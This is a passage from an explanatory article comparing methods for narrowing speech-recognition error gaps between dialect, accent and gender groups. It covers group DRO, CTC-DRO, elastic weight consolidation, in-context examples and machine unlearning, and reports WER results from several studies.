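Here L_ASR is the ordinary recognition loss, θᵢ* is a parameter's value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the recognition loss for that parameter. It is large if small changes to the parameter affect recognition of the general population. With λ = 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 100, but 0.005 if Fᵢ is 1. SalUn, the unlearning method, also ranks parameters by their gradients, but it changes the ones that matter to the forget set.

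The researchers divided users into 126 regions and pretrained the recogniser on 10,000 hours of randomly chosen speech. They then added another 10,000 hours in different ways. The changes in WER, relative to the pretrained model, were:

| Added speech and method | Worst region | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| High-error regions, ordinary fine-tuning | −2.9% | −1.1% |
| High-error regions, elastic weight consolidation | −3.2% | −1.3% |
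| High-error regions, retrained from scratch | −2.3% | −1.0% |
| Random regions, retrained from scratch | −0.9% | −2.1% |

These gains are small. If the worst region had a WER of 20%, a 3.2% relative reduction would bring it to 19.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as fine-tuning with the penalty, so nearly all of the gain came from the added speech. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused no overall forgetting for the penalty to prevent, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to their low learning rate and to pretraining data that already included some of the high-error regions.

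The choice of whose speech to add mattered more than the penalty. Adding randomly chosen speech helped users as a whole the most but helped the worst-performing region the least. Freezing either the encoder or the part that predicts the next piece of text cut the benefit of fine-tuning for that region by about half, so regional differences in both sound and wording seem to contribute to the errors.

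### Giving the worst group more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes how much each group's existing recordings count. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-served group:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and trains the model on Σ q_g L_g. As training proceeds, it updates the weights:

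q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h)

where η sets the speed. Suppose group A has a loss of 1, group B has a loss of 2, both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.5. Group B's weight rises to 0.62 after one update, 0.92 after five and 0.99 after ten if the losses stay the same. Normally they don't, because training on group B's recordings lowers its loss until another group becomes the worst and starts to gain weight.

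Group DRO does directly what unlearning a dominant dialect is meant to do indirectly. In the "see" and "say" example, with 90 recordings from group A and 10 from group B, group DRO would lower the probability of "see" from 0.9 to 0.5, where the two groups' losses are equal. An engineer could reach the same balance by removing 80 of group A's recordings, but with group DRO the recogniser can still learn the sounds that the dialects share from all 90. Either way, it still needs clues to the speaker's accent to choose between the words.

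The method can put all the weight on one group even when its loss is only slightly higher than the others. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the four groups are different sets of prediction targets for the same audio, not groups of speakers. At one training step the losses were 3.29, 3.31, 3.31 and 3.35, and the group with 3.35 had all the weight. With a penalty for departing from equal weights, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 produced weights between 0.23 and 0.28. The model's average WER over five languages was 9.1% without the penalty, 8.4% with the best penalty setting and 8.9% with fixed equal weights.

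This weakness is worse in speech recognition. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, however well the model transcribes them. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, although it was one of the best-recognised languages. A group's loss can also stay high because of features of its recordings that training cannot overcome. Group DRO then keeps increasing that group's weight, and the model neglects the other groups.

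CTC-DRO makes two changes. It calculates each group's loss over batches with about the same total duration of audio, and it divides the loss by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g/(q_g + α)) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h/(q_h + α))

A group that already has a large weight now gains weight more slowly. For two groups with losses of 1 and 2 and α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of approaching 0 and 1.

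Bartelds and colleagues tested this on sets of six languages, in 14 combinations of model, languages and amount of training data. Plain group DRO raised the worst-served language's character error rate (CER) in seven of the 14 and the average in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst CER in all 14 and the average in 13. Its largest improvement was for Cantonese, where the CER fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still too high for most uses.

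These are the clearest gains for a worst-served group from any method that adds no speech data. But the groups were languages, and two dialects of one language share far more words and sounds than two languages do. Showing that the gains carry over to dialects would require repeating the experiment with them.

### Twenty-six accents of English

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* comes closer to that test. In October 2025, Swain and five co-researchers fine-tuned adapters for Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus (EdAcc), 40 hours of conversation divided into 26 accent groups. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a loss that added group DRO, spectral decoupling and invariant risk minimisation. Spectral decoupling discourages overconfidence by penalising large output scores, and invariant risk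 minimisation favours features for which the same output layer works best under all conditions.

Each cell gives the average WER over the 26 groups, in per cent, followed by the gap between the best- and worst-served groups in points:

| | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 24.1 / 30.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 61.1 / 92.6 | 31.8 / 47.6 | 28.2 / 35.3 |
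| Whisper-small | 67.8 / 120.5 | 32.9 / 39.4 | 30.3 / 45.1 |
| Whisper-base | 65.5 / 103.6 | 38.7 / 47.9 | 33.7 / 59.8 |
| Whisper-tiny | 96.0 / 124.0 | 48.9 / 54.1 | 41.0 / 57.8 |
| Seamless-large | 65.3 / 52.7 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 27.1 / 37.6 |
| Seamless-medium | 67.2 / 42.5 | 40.5 / 50.8 | 29.0 / 29.0 |

Whisper-large's average WER fell by 58.7%, or 34.2 points, which is the headline improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 31.6 of those points and the fairness terms for 2.6. The fairness terms lowered the average WER for all seven models. But compared with ordinary fine-tuning, they narrowed the gap for only three models and widened it for four, including Whisper-base, where it grew by almost 12 points. Used alone, group DRO gave every Whisper model a higher average WER than ordinary fine-tuning did, although it helped both Seamless models.

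The gap can widen without the worst-served group losing accuracy. The researchers report that the combined loss improved recognition of every accent for Whisper, and of all but Urdu and Indian English for Seamless. If so, the gap grew because the better-served groups gained more. But the 40 hours are spread over 26 groups, so the best and worst figures may each depend on very few speakers.

### Whether the gains carry over

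A remedy can work on the collection that supplied its training data and fail elsewhere. Elghazaly and three colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small on Fair-Speech in four ways and tested it on three other collections as well. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried equal numbers of recordings from men and women, extra recordings with the speaker's voice converted to the other gender, and a contrastive loss that draws together the representations of a sentence and its converted copy. They tried the contrastive loss at two strengths. Each cell gives women's WER and then men's, in per cent:

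| | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech | EdAcc | Clinical interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1 / 15.2 | 7.3 / 7.9 | 29.1 / 31.3 | 20.1 / 21.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.2 / 8.4 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 39.1 / 40.8 | 43.6 / 42.2 |
| Equal recordings | 5.7 / 10.1 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 16.6 / 17.5 |
| Converted voices | 5.5 / 9.9 | 8.4 / 9.3 | 26.8 / 29.5 | 17.6 / 18.7 |
| Contrastive, weak | 5.2 / 9.3 | 11.2 / 12.4 | 36.8 / 37.7 | 46.3 / 43.1 |
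| Contrastive, strong | 5.6 / 10.1 | 8.2 / 9.0 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 19.3 / 20.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the lowest WER for men and the smallest gender gap on Fair-Speech, but it doubled men's WER in the clinical interviews. On EdAcc, the weak contrastive loss cut the gender gap from 2.2 points to 0.9, but this was another case of levelling down, because men's WER rose by more than six points.

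The paper credits the more consistent results on other collections to balancing the speakers, but the learning rate is a more likely explanation. The two versions that failed on other collections, ordinary fine-tuning and the weak contrastive loss, used a rate 100 times higher than the other three. The original training set was also nearly balanced, with 9,639 recordings by men and 11,537 by women, so equalising the numbers changed little. The table does show that adjusting a model heavily to one collection can undo its accuracy on others, which is as much a danger for unlearning as for fine-tuning.

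The original model's results on EdAcc also cast doubt on the size of the gains for 26 accents. Whisper-small had WERs of 29% and 31% here, less than half of Swain and colleagues' 67.8% baseline. Averaging by accent instead of by gender explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Fine-tuning may have adapted their models to the corpus's transcription style, or stopped them from repeating phrases, as well as improving their recognition of accents.

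### When might unlearning still be preferable?

Unlearning might still be the better choice for an engineer who lacks something that the other remedies require. Their requirements are:

| Remedy | Speech from the under-served group | Original training data | Access to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mined recordings | Untranscribed | No | Yes |
| Synthetic accents | A few recordings | No, but other transcribed speech | Yes |
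| Self-supervised adapters | Several hours, untranscribed | No, but other transcribed speech | Yes |
| One LoRA per accent | A few hours, transcribed | No | Yes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Transcribed | No, once the F values exist | Yes |
| Group DRO | Only what is in the training set | Yes, with group labels | Yes |
| Unlearning | None | The forget set, and usually the retain set | Yes |

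Group DRO, like unlearning, needs no new speech from the under-served group, and it uses much the same data and labels. A company without such speech, the most obvious candidate for unlearning, could therefore use group DRO instead. The company is also unlikely to lack speech from the group for long. Halychanskyi and colleagues found that three recordings were enough to build their accent generator, and three-quarters of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed were willing to contribute their voices. The company also needs recordings from the group to find out whether unlearning helped, and measuring a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. When it recruits those speakers, it can ask a few more people for training speech.

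If the group's speech is missing from the training data, group DRO has no examples of it to reweight. The recogniser then depends entirely on what it has learned from other dialects. In the Irish experiments, speakers whose dialect was missing had much higher WERs, and there is little reason to expect that removing a second dialect through unlearning would help them.

A company without the means to retrain is in a similar position. Unlearning is cheaper than training from scratch, but so is fine-tuning, and Bagat's most accurate averaged adapter involved training less than 4% as many parameters as Whisper-small has. Customers who can use a model but not alter it can't apply unlearning to it.

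Some of those customers can still adapt a model by giving it examples. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested this with Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers*. Before each recording the model had to transcribe, they gave it up to 12 transcribed recordings, about 50 seconds in all, by the same speaker or someone with a similar accent. This lowered WER by an average of 19.7%, or 1.2 percentage points, without changing any of the model's parameters.

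The benefit was uneven. WER fell most for native Spanish speakers living in the United States, from 12.7% to 9.3%, though most of that fall came from one person whose WER dropped from 63.9% to 41.0%. In a collection of mainly American speakers, WER fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, and speakers with German or Indian backgrounds gained more than those from the US. For non-native speakers reading sentences from the same set, WER fell only from 6.5% to 6.2%, so the gap between the two collections grew from 4.0 to 4.6 points. For Mandarin speakers, WER rose from 7.4% to 7.7%. Compared with using no examples, using a single example raised the non-native speakers' WER to 10.5%.

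Group DRO and elastic weight consolidation add no parameters to the finished model, and averaged LoRAs merge into the existing ones, so a limit on the model's size is no reason to prefer unlearning either.

The case for unlearning is stronger when a company must unlearn or retrain regardless of the effect on fairness, because speakers have withdrawn consent or a licence has expired. If the recordings come mostly from an under-served dialect, removing them could widen the gap, and the company could use the remedies above to compensate. If they come from the dominant dialect, other speakers might benefit, but the retraining experiments give little reason to count on it.

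Unlearning also has a plausible use where some of the training data is wrong. Suppose one of a company's contractors "corrected" AAE grammar in thousands of transcripts and another did not. Fine-tuning on repaired transcripts would be the better remedy, because it would teach the recogniser what the speakers said, but someone would have to listen to every recording. Unlearning the first contractor's transcripts would need only a record of who made them. The company could test this by retraining a small recogniser without those transcripts and checking whether it more often transcribes habitual "be" and omitted verbs as spoken, using AAE speakers who were not in the training data.
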